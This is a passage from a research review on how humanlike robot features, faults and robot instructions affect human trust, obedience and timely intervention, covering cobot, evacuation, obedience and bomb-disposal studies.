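Roesler (2023), in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, changed only the written description of the Panda arm, which presented it either as a colleague called Paul with human characteristics or as a tool with the model name PR-5. The robot guided 51 people through the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs from one peg to another. Participants had the correct moves on paper and were told to press an emergency button if the robot deviated from them.

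General trust did not differ significantly between Paul and PR-5. However, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, because the description did not make the robot seem more humanlike and the sample was smaller than Roesler had planned.

Participants found Paul easier to understand than PR-5, with average ratings of 3.02 and 2.59 on a four-point scale. The robots moved in exactly the same way, so participants felt they understood Paul better without having any better information about it. Roesler warns that this could give people a false idea of how the robot works. An operator might then explain away an odd movement when they should press the stop button. But this was only one of several scales, and the result needs to be replicated.

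In *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, Wittmann (2024) expected people to trust a humanlike cobot more than a mechanical-looking one, but found no significant difference. The 65 participants each worked with one of the two cobots in a virtual assembly hall, and trust rose in both groups during the experiment. Getting used to a robot that works properly may therefore matter more for trust than its design, at least over a short period.

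### Trust after a fault

Faults changed trust much more clearly than eyes or names did. In the Lego experiment, average trust rose from 74 to 80 out of 100 while the robot made no mistakes and fell back to 73 after the two wrong bricks. In Roesler's experiment, average trust fell from 85 to 64 after a single wrong instruction. The size of the drop did not differ reliably with the robot's humanlike features or with how understandable the fault was.

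This supports part of the trust explanation, since people should become more willing to intervene once they have seen a robot fail. But the Lego experiment is also a reason for caution in inferring behaviour from ratings. Roesler and Onnasch measured how long participants took to assemble and check the parts, and expected people who trusted the robot less to check more thoroughly. That time fell by more than a quarter before the faults and did not rise after them, although participants then said they trusted the robot less.

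Practice may explain this. People get faster at putting Lego bricks together, and the improvement could have hidden a few extra moments of checking. Or the lower ratings may have been a reasonable judgement about the robot that didn't affect how participants worked.

*Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) also found a gap between ratings and behaviour. Its 56 participants moved objects together with a robot arm in virtual reality. The arm's speed affected their reported experience more than their behaviour or performance, and they reported more surprise and fear when it moved faster. An operator may therefore feel quite differently about two robots but treat them similarly.

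### Eyes and attention

A robot's eyes could also slow a stop by attracting attention. In *Impact of anthropomorphic robot design on trust and attention in industrial human-robot interaction*, Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021) found that robot eyes drew attention away from relevant parts of the task. In *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI*, Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt (2023) attribute such distraction to purely decorative eyes that don't correspond to the robot's movements.

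Looking at the screen is a more direct threat to stopping than a slightly higher trust score. If an operator is looking there when the arm swings wide, the movement begins at the edge of their vision, and Beauchamp found that people let the arm travel further in that case. No experiment seems to have tested the two findings together, so it isn't known how much further the arm might travel when the robot has eyes.

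In *The robot eyes don't have it* (2023), Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues, at the University of Coimbra and other institutions, tested 38 people in virtual reality. A two-armed cobot called Baxter passed them a tool across a table. Its screen either showed eyes that followed the moving hand or was switched off. Each participant worked with Baxter in both conditions and at two distances.

Participants trusted the Baxter robot slightly more when it had eyes. The difference was statistically reliable, but at 0.07 points on a five-point scale, it was almost certainly too small to affect safety. Participants also took longer to complete the task when Baxter had eyes (p = 0.045), mainly when it stood too far away to touch them. A few said that being watched by the robot was unpleasant and weird.

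Pilacinski and colleagues think the eyes may have been distracting. They also report that participants' pupils were wider when Baxter had no eyes, and take this as a sign that people were more comfortable with the eyeless robot. That evidence is weak, because pupils also widen when people sense danger, and participants' pupils were wider when Baxter was close enough to hit them. The slower work is better evidence of distraction, but taking a tool from a robot at one's own pace is very different from reacting to a fault.

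A robot's eyes may be useful if they show where its arm is about to go. In the experiment by Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt, 39 people looked at a computer screen that showed a picture of a display. On the display were arrows, photographed human eyes or one of two simple designs for robot eyes, which pointed towards a place where a letter might appear. Participants pressed a key to identify the letter.

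Participants responded faster with either robot design than with the human eyes, by 101 milliseconds for one and 54 for the other. The researchers think simple, high-contrast eyes trigger the reflex to follow someone's gaze and are easier to see. However, they did not report a significant advantage over arrows, which can show direction without giving the robot a face.

The display pointed the wrong way in about a fifth of the trials, and participants then took 142 milliseconds longer to find the letter. A robot arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 3.6 centimetres in that time. The experiment did not use a robot, and finding a letter differs from noticing a dangerous movement. Still, the result suggests that if a robot's eyes usually predict the arm's path, an operator could take longer to notice when a fault sends the arm elsewhere.

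More recent studies are closer to workplace conditions. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025) examined performance, trust and visual attention in an industrial setting. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) had people predict the movements of a real cobot that displayed eyes, arrows or no cue, then repeated the whole study with new participants.

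Pupil Labs, which makes eye-tracking equipment, explains the reasoning behind the 2026 experiment. People should keep looking at the display if its cues are reliable. If the cues are unreliable, people should look at the arm, because only its movement still provides accurate information.

A display that is nearly always right gives operators a good reason to watch it instead of the arm, so they won't be watching the arm when the display is wrong. Designers could reduce this risk by placing the cue close to the moving part. They could also blank the display when the controller detects an error, although this wouldn't help with faults the controller misses.

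### A talking car

The best evidence that humanlike features increase trust in a machine comes from a driving simulator experiment. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, assigned each of 100 people to one of three cars. The first was an ordinary car that they drove themselves. The second could control its own speed and steering, and an experimenter explained its features. The third had the same self-driving features, but it was named Iris, and a recorded female voice gave much the same explanations.

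During the second of two short drives, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers had designed the crash to be practically unavoidable. They recorded how much each person's heart rate rose afterwards and had students rate from video how startled each person looked. They counted a smaller reaction as greater trust.

People in the self-driving car called Iris reacted less to the crash than those in the nameless one, a moderately large difference of 0.68 standard deviations. But their questionnaire ratings of trust after the first drive did not differ significantly (p = 0.14). The claim that people trusted Iris more therefore depends mainly on their reactions to the crash.

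A calmer reaction is an indirect sign of trust, because a friendly voice might relax people whatever they think of the car's driving. The two physical measures were also only weakly correlated (0.28), so they may not have measured the same thing. Staying calm could also help an operator who needs to stop a machine, as long as they have noticed the danger.

The researchers showed that people saw Iris as more humanlike than the nameless car, which the cobot experiments had failed to do with their own robots. But the researchers measured this by asking people how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These are close to questions about competence, so it isn't surprising that people who gave the car high scores also trusted it.

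This may be why the voice raised trust when eyes on a cobot did not. Iris talked about what the car was doing, which could make its driving seem deliberate. Decorative eyes on a screen give no information about whether a robot can pick the right brick. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the experiments also differ in many other ways, including the machine and the measures of trust.

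The simulator study gives little support for the next step of the trust explanation, that people who trust a machine watch it less. Participants in both self-driving cars looked away less than 3% of the time. However, each drive lasted about six minutes and the situation was unfamiliar. Someone who had travelled with Iris every morning for a year might well look away more.

Participants also blamed Iris less for the crash than they blamed the nameless car. If the same happened with a factory robot, a crew might be too quick to blame something else after an accident and restart the machine before anyone had examined it. In the simulator the other vehicle really was at fault, so it wasn't a mistake to blame Iris less. The experiment can't show whether people would also excuse a humanlike machine that had caused the accident.

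### The wider evidence

The largest summary of this research is *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (2021), by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch. It combines 187 effect sizes from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. The studies averaged fewer than 80 people each, often divided among several groups.

The results depend on the kind of humanlike feature and on what researchers measured. According to Roesler, the meta-analysis found no significant effect of names, stories and other context on what people reported or did. Far fewer studies tested these features than tested robots' appearance, so a real effect could have gone undetected. The finding fits the lack of a difference in trust between Paul and PR-5.

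The same team's follow-up on social robots, *Embodiment matters in social HRI research* (2023), compared studies that used pictures or videos of robots with studies in which people met a robot in person. Pilacinski and colleagues cite it as finding that humanlike design had no positive effect on perceived safety, empathy or people's performance. They add that the effects of humanlike design on behaviour varied greatly between studies, probably because the settings differed.

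Whether a robot is physically present matters a good deal for operators, because a real robot can hit them and they have a task they might neglect. People rating photographs face neither risk, so an average that combines their ratings with results from work beside real machines could be accurate and still be of little use to a factory manager. Behaviour also varies widely, which is another reason to test the particular robot and task. Results from a receptionist robot or a toy may not apply to a welding arm.

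So far, little evidence supports the trust explanation in industrial work. Adding eyes or a name to a cobot has made people trust it slightly more, slightly less or about the same. The explanation could still hold for robots that talk about what they are doing, as Iris did, or for people who see a capable mind in the machine. It could also hold for robots that give advice, which people may follow for reasons that have little to do with how the robots look.

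### How many experiments measured an intervention

In the final step of the trust explanation, people stop the robot late. None of the five experiments on humanlike features described in most detail above measured this.

| Experiment | Humanlike features | Behaviour or physical reaction measured | Measured an intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz, Heafner and Epley | Name, gender and voice | Heart rate, startle, looking away | No |
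| Roesler and Onnasch | Eyes and name | Time to assemble and check parts | No |
| Roesler | Name and description | None reported | No, although people pressed a button |
| Pilacinski and colleagues | Eyes | Task time, pupil size, pulse | No |
| Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt | Eyes | Key presses and eye movements | No |

Roesler's experiment came closest to testing how operators use a stop control. Participants had to watch for errors and press a mock emergency button when they saw one, but the button was there to make sure everyone had noticed the fault. The paper doesn't report how quickly people pressed it or whether anyone needed prompting. Comparing the response times for Paul and PR-5 would have directly tested whether a name delays a stop, although the fault was a wrong instruction in a puzzle and endangered nobody.

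The experiments from the 1980s have the opposite limitation, since they measured stops but used only plain industrial arms. Combining the two approaches should be fairly easy. Researchers could repeat the overrun experiment with an arm that has eyes, a name or a voice, give participants a second task, and measure where they look as well as when they press the button. They would also need to ask whether participants saw a mind in the robot.

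Such an experiment would need about 320 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an average delay of a tenth of a second. This assumes that each person stops the robot only once and that reaction times vary as much as in the Japanese study, where the standard deviation was about 0.45 seconds. With 25 people per group, about as many as in Roesler's experiment, researchers could reliably detect only delays of about 0.36 seconds or more. The arm moves 9 centimetres in 0.36 seconds.

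Experiments could use fewer participants by having each one stop the robot several times. But participants would then come to expect the fault, as Helander's did, and would probably react faster than an operator whose robot has worked properly for months.

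## Experiments on following a robot's instructions against a rule or a person

Some robots give workers instructions. A cobot might announce that a worker can skip a check, that its cell is safe to enter, or that everyone should stand back. The worker then has to weigh the announcement against a written rule, a warning sign or a supervisor's order. People who follow the robot too readily could leave a machine running when the rules require them to stop it. But following it readily would protect them when it is right to tell them to stand back.

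### A guide robot in a simulated fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in a fire when it had just guided them badly. Volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article (Georgia Tech, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). A hidden researcher controlled the robot. In the main experiment, it guided half of the 26 people efficiently. It took the other half into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before finding the right one.

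Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although they could have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

The earlier errors made no detectable difference, but only 13 people had seen them, so the true share who would ignore an unreliable robot could still be as high as 25%.

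The researchers then tried more serious failures on another 16 people. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* gives the size of each group, and Computerworld reports how many people followed the robot in two of those groups. In *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants overall followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. Subtraction gives the remaining figures.

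| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited beside it | Used the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided them well before the fire | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided them badly before the fire | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down before the fire | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stood immobilised | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Mistakes during the fire put some people off, as the last row suggests, but these groups are tiny.

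People are much more critical of a robot on a screen than of a physical one. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual emergency in which 75% of participants followed a robot that offered to lead them to an exit. Only 60% followed it if it had made a mistake earlier, and fewer than 12% did if a crowd was also running the other way.

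Georgia Tech's researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of the physical experiment. But participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism, according to Wagner's slides, so some may have followed the robot because they felt safe. Participants focused on the robot and few noticed the exit sign, according to the same slides, so those who missed the sign were not choosing the robot over it. A talking robot could similarly distract an operator from a warning light that they would otherwise have obeyed.

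Nayyar, Paik and colleagues also tested a guide robot in a later experiment, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023). They set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with 112 people. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95% followed it. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites the risk that people will follow a faulty robot into danger as one reason to build robots that simply keep out of evacuees' way.

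### Requests to break a rule

*The Effect of Interdependence and Co-presence on Compliance with a Rule-breaking Robot* (Geitung, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, used a task closer to factory work. Participants sorted boxes by colour in a virtual warehouse. A robot brought the boxes to some participants and did unrelated work beside the others. Occasionally a box of ambiguous colour appeared, and the robot asked the participant to do something that broke the sorting rules.

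Working with the robot did not significantly change how many people complied or how long they hesitated. Geitung suggests that the task may have been too short, the instructions too unclear, and compliance already too high to rise much. Participants' comments indicated that they were thinking more about the logic of the task than about their relationship with the robot. This is understandable, because a rule about colours gives little guidance when the colour is unclear. The rule is much clearer when a robot suggests that a worker enter the cell without locking off the power.

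Wagner's slides also describe a 2017 experiment by Booth and colleagues, in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students had recently received a security warning and did not know they were in an experiment. When the robot had an excuse for entering, 80% opened the door. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in.

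People may also follow a robot against their own memory. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Many participants were likely to follow its recommendations even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference. The paper calls this overtrust and suggests that accepting a machine's instructions takes less effort than questioning them. But it is hard to say that people fully trust a robot they suspect is faulty or might be carrying a bomb.

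### Compliance without trust

Researchers often treat following a robot's instructions as a measure of trust. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) questioned this by asking people why they would comply, without mentioning trust. They noted that Robinette and colleagues had asked participants whether following the robot meant they trusted it, which may have prompted them to say yes.

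An online study asked 50 people whether they would follow a robot's instructions in three scenarios. In the first, a fire alarm sounds and an unfamiliar robot asks the person to follow it; 94% said they would. In the second, a robot asks for a driving licence or other identification, and 26% said they would hand it over. In the third, a robot says that a cleaning robot nearby has malfunctioned and asks the person to unplug its internet cable immediately, and 32% said they would.

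One typical answer about the fire was "my only option is to follow". Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that an action shows trust only if people feel they are taking a risk and have a choice. People in an unfamiliar burning building may feel they have no choice. The request for identification involves both a risk and a choice, and most people refused it.

An operator beside a robot arm usually does have an obvious alternative, the stop button, so the near-total compliance in the fire experiments is a poor guide to how often operators would obey a robot that told them to carry on. The request to unplug the cleaning robot is more like a decision about a stop control, but the answers varied too much to give a reliable figure. In another of the team's studies, 46 people watched the scenarios on video, and between 66% and 88% said they would pull the cable, depending on which robot asked. Participants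 in both studies only said what they would do and had no real cable to pull.

If an experiment records only whether people obeyed, it also can't show whether an operator complied reluctantly and kept watching the robot or trusted it and looked away.

### When a robot tells people to carry on

A robot can also pressure someone who wants to stop. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring and colleagues (2021) asked people to find military vehicles in blurry radar images, with a coach called Alex. Participants could press a button to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they pressed it, the coach urged them to keep practising, with increasingly insistent prompts adapted from Milgram's obedience experiments. The fourth time, Alex said that their performance was sufficient but that it was "absolutely essential" to continue.

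The coach was either a woman or a robot. The researchers measured how long people kept working between their first and fifth attempts to move on. They tested 60 civilians, then 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. The humanlikeness scores below come from a database that rates robots by features such as faces, arms and skin.

| Coach | Humanlikeness (0 to 100) | Extra practice, civilians | Extra practice, cadets |
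|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Not rated | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 46 | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Baxter, a large two-armed robot | 27 | Not tested | 7.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba, a disc on wheels | 0.4 | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |

People continued a dull task for about ten minutes after they wanted to stop, and they worked as carefully for the robots as for the woman. They may have been obeying the experimenter who introduced the coach, and this cannot be ruled out because every group had a coach. Although the cadets had trained to follow orders, they complied with the robots about as much as the civilians did.

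In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Cormier and colleagues (2016) found that about half of their participants continued a tedious task for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The task was renaming computer files by hand. With a small humanoid in charge, 46% kept going until the time ran out, compared with 86% with a human experimenter.

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński found no such human advantage when they repeated Milgram's shock experiment in 2023. Ninety per cent of participants went to the end of the shock scale whether a robot or a person gave the orders. Obedience was so high that a difference would have been hard to detect. The experiment does show that people may obey a robot in something worse than boring work, at least when they assume that a research institution backs the robot.

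These experiments compared people who took orders from a robot with others who took them from a person. Nobody had to choose between the two, as an operator might if a supervisor said "stop" while a robot said "continue", so the results don't establish that the supervisor would easily overrule the robot.

Giving a robot more authority does not always make it more persuasive. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a Nao robot try to change people's answers in attention and memory tasks. It was more persuasive when they presented it as a peer than when it controlled rewards and penalties. But in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young suggest that people may obey a robot more when they see it as an authority, and Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act with authority. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. People may resent a boss who tries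 to change an answer they have already settled on, but welcome firm directions when they are lost in a smoky corridor. An experienced operator who disagrees with a cobot is more like someone who has already settled on an answer.

### A robot that orders people to stop

It also matters for safety whether people obey a robot that tells them not to go somewhere. On two Sunday afternoons, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney stationed a PR2, a large robot with two arms, in front of a building's exit. The robot told people the exit was closed and they should use another one 30 metres away. Nobody had signed up for an experiment, so those who obeyed were probably not trying to please a researcher.

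When the robot held a sign and only spoke, 29 of 37 people (78%) obeyed. When it had no sign but spread its arms and rose to its full height as people approached, 29 of 48 (60%) did. The more aggressive behaviour may have made people less likely to obey, but removing the sign may also have mattered, and the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1 percentage point more obedience with the aggressive robot to 37 points less).

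The researchers concluded that people probably obeyed out of trust rather than fear, partly because those who obeyed gave higher ratings when asked how safe they felt. But a 5 on that scale meant "extremely unsafe", so a high rating may have meant that someone felt unsafe, which makes the ratings weak evidence of trust.

*Politeness Counts* (2022) reports that a guard's politeness strongly affected people's impressions of the guard in four experiments on access checks. Participants only looked at pictures or animations, so politeness might improve those impressions without making anyone obey. In Sydney, four in ten people ignored the robot when it spread its arms, although obeying would have meant only a short walk. A robot's spoken warning would be a poor substitute for a locked gate or a light curtain.

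### Whether humanlike robots get more obedience

Most of these experiments can't show an effect of anthropomorphism. Robinette and colleagues changed how well the guide robot performed, not how human it looked. Geitung changed how closely people worked with the robot, and Saunderson and Nejat changed the robot's role. Their results show that people defer to machines in some situations, but people might defer just as readily to a machine that isn't humanlike, such as an exit sign that gives spoken instructions.

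Across Haring and colleagues' two experiments combined, people practised about 1.6 minutes less for the humanoid Nao than for the disc-shaped Roomba (95% confidence interval from 4.5 minutes less to 1.3 minutes more). A humanlike body therefore probably does little to increase obedience in a task like this. Geiskkovitch and colleagues also found no effect of the robot's body in their file-renaming experiments.

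Weerawardhana and colleagues got mixed results when they compared a robot with a humanlike upper body to a small box on wheels.

| Request | Would obey the humanlike robot | Would obey the box on wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Follow me to the assembly point | 93% | 79% |
| Give me your identification | 25% | 38% |
| Unplug the other robot's cable | 66% | 88% |

The paper reports a significant difference overall, but not a separate test for each request. The robots also differed in size. Some people thought the larger one looked professional, and one compared its broad shoulders to a policeman's. Others preferred the small one because it was cute or unthreatening. A robot's looks may therefore matter mainly because they suggest whether it is fit for the job, which people can judge without seeing a mind in it.

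The Sydney researchers asked people how human the robot's behaviour had seemed. Those who obeyed rated it 2.74 out of 5 on average and those who didn't rated it 2.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Haring and colleagues did not ask their participants this. Their robots all introduced themselves as Alex and spoke in the same synthetic voice, so participants may have thought the disc on wheels had as much of a mind as the humanoid.

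## Interviews, workplace observation and accident records

Most people in the laboratory experiments interacted with their robot once, for less than an hour. Military bomb-disposal technicians may use the same robot for months and then have to drive it up to a bomb that could destroy it. If attachment makes people reluctant to risk a robot, that reluctance should be easier to find in this job than in most others.

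### The bomb-disposal interviews

Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel, 22 men and one woman, for *The Quiet Professional*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington. They were 22 to 49 years old and had served for an average of 13 years. Their robots, such as the TALON and the PackBot, were remote-controlled vehicles on tracks or wheels. A technician drives the robot from a safe distance, watching through its cameras, and uses it to inspect a suspected bomb, pull it apart or place an explosive charge beside it. When the robot can't do the job, someone puts on a protective suit and walks up to the bomb, so holding the robot back often means sending a person instead.

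Carpenter looked for participants on social media, by email and with fliers in veterans' hospitals and near bases, but had most success when one participant led her to another. She wanted people with long experience of robots, not a representative sample. Technicians who know each other may also share jokes and attitudes, so readers can't infer from this group how common any view is in the military as a whole.

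The interviews lasted about forty minutes. Nine took place in coffee shops and fourteen over Skype. Carpenter's twelve scripted questions included ones about the technicians' job and training, how they divided tasks with the robot, a memorable story about robots, and how they felt about the robot they had worked with the longest. None of the scripted questions was about whether feelings about a robot had ever changed a decision. That topic came up in follow-up questions, which varied between interviews.

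### Tools with names

Before the interview, each technician wrote or gave a definition of a robot. Twenty-two of the 23 used words such as "tool", "machine", "device" or "mechanical". The other, whom Carpenter calls Connor (all names are pseudonyms), said "remote platform", which is also an impersonal term.

Connor's team named every robot. Towards the end of their tour, the three men slept in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the aisle, and the most junior of them called it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle with. After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team named later robots after film stars and musicians, choosing the names by vote. Wade called his robot Fido because he looked after it like a dog. Brady named his Elly and called her "honey" as he coaxed her along while taking bombs apart.

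Names like these show that people enjoy treating a robot as a character, but they are poor evidence that anyone thinks it has a mind. Connor said the naming was a way to be funny and keep morale up. Jed had served in two teams, a younger one that named its robots and an older one that didn't, so the habit seems to depend on the team as well as the person. Carpenter found that the technicians knew what they were doing and usually joked about it, which fits Clark and Fischer's comparison of robots with puppets.

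Several technicians saw themselves in the robot, rather than a tool or a companion. David called it an extension of his hands. Simon said he could tell who was driving a robot from the way it worked, and Jed's ideal robot was a remote-controlled copy of his own body. The sympathy explanation doesn't fit this attitude well, because an operator who feels this way doesn't see the robot as having a separate will that might object to an order. Carpenter cites a 2009 experiment by Groom and colleagues which suggests that people more readily see robots as extensions of themselves when the robots look less human. If so, a humanlike bomb-disposal robot might seem less like the operator's hands and more like somebody else.

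The interviews offer little support for the trust explanation. Technicians valued the robots highly but complained about them constantly. Aaron said that if his team felt anything towards the robot, it was "anger and frustration", because it kept losing radio contact and sometimes spun in circles for no reason he could find. Mino had little confidence in a robot that swerved into walls. Omar didn't even want a robot to right itself after a fall unless he told it to. Operators who see a machine fail this often have good reason to keep watching it, and they are reminded of that in a way that operators of a factory robot that runs for months without a fault are not.

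### What they said about losing a robot

When a bomb destroyed his robot, Jed was angry that someone had blown it up, a little melancholy, and glad it was the robot and not the team. In one answer, he said the robot had given its life, called it just a machine, and ended with "Poor little fella." Ben also felt a loss, though nowhere near what he would feel for a wounded friend. He remembered a colleague whose robot blew up during an operation. The next day, someone had put up a sign outside asking the colleague, by name, why he had killed the robot.

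Other accounts describe similar rituals. *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, Armstrong's university news article about Carpenter's research, reports that some technicians spoke of holding a funeral. Macmillan (2010) describes a robot called Gordon, which a roadside bomb destroyed in Iraq within three months of its arrival. A soldier wrote an account of its final days, and troops sent many other destroyed robots home draped in American flags. Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) mentions honorary promotions and Purple Hearts, the medal for soldiers wounded or killed in action.

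These stories of robot funerals are better evidence of affection than of reluctance to risk the robots, since soldiers had sent each of them into danger. We can't tell from them how often soldiers held a robot back, because a robot that was held back would never have had a funeral. The stories also cover only a handful of a very large number of missions. The science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons cites a manufacturer's estimate that the company's robots had carried out around 20,000 explosive-removal operations in Afghanistan and Iraq.

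Carpenter asked Brady whether danger to the robot had ever affected his decisions. "Yes and no," he replied. He would always rather lose a robot than a person, and he didn't think he would miss a particular robot, because the team had spares. But he said every robot handled differently. After four months with one, he knew how loose or tight its controls were, and if it blew up he would have to learn a new one.

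Brady therefore had a reason to protect a familiar robot that had nothing to do with its feelings. Wade had an even stronger reason. He kept his robot clean, charged and safely stowed because if something happened to it, "it was your turn", meaning that a technician would have to approach the next bomb. Jed said that losing a robot brought him one step closer to getting out of the truck himself. These men may have been attached to their robots, but their care doesn't establish that, because they would have had good reason to take the same care of a machine they disliked.

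According to Carpenter, the technicians said that the risk of losing a robot did not affect their decisions. Rashad said the military uses robots "because they're expendable". Carpenter remained worried, and told Armstrong, "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making." She is more cautious in the dissertation, where she acknowledges that she had less information about whether treating robots socially influenced decisions. Her concern was partly about the future, since the military was developing robots that looked more like people or animals.

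Military dogs show why Carpenter might worry despite what the technicians told her. The US military officially classified its working dogs as equipment too, but she quotes an Air Force base spokesperson on how their handlers see them: "You can walk away from a damaged tank, but not your dog." How people define something may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do for it. But a dog can suffer, and its handler knows this, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone would do as much for a TALON robot.

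### Why interviews can't settle the question

A technician may not know whether attachment affected a decision. Suppose Brady waited twenty seconds longer before sending Elly to a bomb than he would have with an unfamiliar robot. He could notice this only by comparing the mission with a similar one that used another robot, and he told Carpenter that every robot was different. He would probably remember the twenty seconds as time spent studying the bomb.

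Emotions may also be hard to recall because technicians put them aside while they work. Marcus said that he tended to feel the stress of a mission after it was over. If affection for a robot is delayed in the same way, that could explain why the men reported grieving for it afterwards but not hesitating beforehand. But someone who has learned to set feelings aside may also be bad at noticing when they affect his decisions.

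Answering honestly could also be embarrassing. Technicians depend on each other for their lives, and many described their colleagues as family, so admitting to sparing a robot could mean admitting to having put a colleague at risk. People can have second thoughts even about small matters of wording. When Carpenter let two serving technicians check her findings, one asked her to soften his remark that "you always have problems" with robots.

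The sample is also small. Even if the 23 technicians had been chosen at random and had all firmly denied that attachment affects their decisions, the true share of technicians for whom it does could be as high as 15%. A single such decision could kill someone, so 15% would be too many to ignore.

None of this shows that Carpenter's worry is justified. Sadness after a robot's destruction doesn't prove that anyone was slow to risk it, and people often do things they know will make them sad. A better test would be a training exercise in which some technicians use the robot they have worked with for months and others use a replacement. Researchers could record how long each technician takes to send the robot forward, and whether anyone sends a person instead. The familiar and replacement robots would have to handle identically, or a dislike of learning new controls, like Brady's, could explain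 the result.

Researchers should also look at what happens to stuck robots. Jeremy, an Army team leader, described it as a practical nuisance that someone may have to fetch a robot when it gets stuck or loses its connection. But affection for the robot could directly endanger technicians, who might go after it when it would be wiser to leave it behind. Mission records could show whether teams take greater risks to recover robots they have had for a long time.

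### The test that a colonel stopped

In another military story, someone stopped a robot out of concern for it. Joel Garreau told the story in the Washington Post in May 2007, and New Atlas' *The inhumane treatment of robots* (2007) summarised it a few days later. The roboticist Mark Tilden was demonstrating a machine, about five feet long and resembling a stick insect, that cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg and continuing on the rest. When it was hobbling towards the next mine on its last leg, an Army colonel became distressed and ordered Tilden to stop, declaring the demonstration inhumane.

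If the story is accurate, it is a clear example of sympathy leading someone to stop a robot sooner. The machine was working as Tilden had designed it to, and the summary mentions no danger to anyone. Its limp was apparently enough to win the colonel's sympathy without a plea. Oberlender and Erel's students reacted similarly to a collapsing robot arm.

The colonel could presumably stop a demonstration without endangering anyone. In a real minefield, stopping the robot would leave mines in the ground for someone to step on. Stopping a factory robot too early is usually safer than stopping it too late, but that is not true of a robot doing a dangerous job in a person's place.

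Two sources make a demonstration like the one in the story believable. Tilden (1995), in *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines*, proposed cheap walking machines that would keep going after losing several limbs. He noted that they would not be "intelligent enough to 'understand' that they are in a minefield". Arthur (1996), in *Minesweeping robots apply to the US Army*, reported that Tilden was negotiating a contract to clear unexploded munitions from an Army testing range and planning a walking machine five feet high.

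The stop itself is harder to confirm. In *Autonomous Biomorphic Robots as Platforms for Sensors*, Tilden, Hasslacher and colleagues (1996) described field tests of six robots at the Yuma test range. The solar-powered ones all failed in the heat, and the simpler designs dug themselves into the sand or caught their feet between rocks. They mention no live mines and no officer calling a halt. But the report covers only one project, and the demonstration could have taken place later.

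Even the date of the demonstration is uncertain. New Atlas wrote that it had happened recently and that Tilden was developing the robot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. However, the robotics site Robohub reports that he had left Los Alamos to design toys, and by 2007 he was already famous for his toy robots. The demonstration may well have been several years old when newspapers reported it.

The story also fits a point Tilden had been making for years. In 1996 he told Arthur, "You can't have a minesweeping robot that looks cute," because people would become attached to it and not send it out to do its job. He may have learned this from the colonel, if the demonstration had already happened. Or, if he was the newspaper's source, he may have remembered a more complicated event in a way that supported his point.

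The summary doesn't name the colonel or quote any explanation from him. He may have meant "inhumane" half as a joke, or simply not have wanted to see any more of a machine with one leg left. It is reasonable to believe that an officer stopped a demonstration and objected to it in roughly these terms. But a single press story shows only that sympathy could plausibly lead to a stop, not how often it does.

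### Factories and accident reports

Sauppé and Mutlu reported in 2015 that factory workers can also come to see the cobots they work with as colleagues. Stopping a cobot is much less serious than sending a robot towards a bomb, because the cobot will normally be working again within minutes. Even a worker who is fond of it therefore has little reason to hesitate to stop it. Too much trust could be a bigger problem than fondness, since people often give an experienced workmate a moment to correct a mistake before they step in.

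Observers in a factory could check this without relying on anyone's memory. Cobots jam, drop parts and misplace them, and each time somebody has to decide whether to intervene. An observer could time these decisions on video and compare workers who talk about the cobot as a colleague with workers who don't. The comparison could mislead, because the workers who like the cobot best may also know it best, and may wait because they can tell that a fault is harmless.

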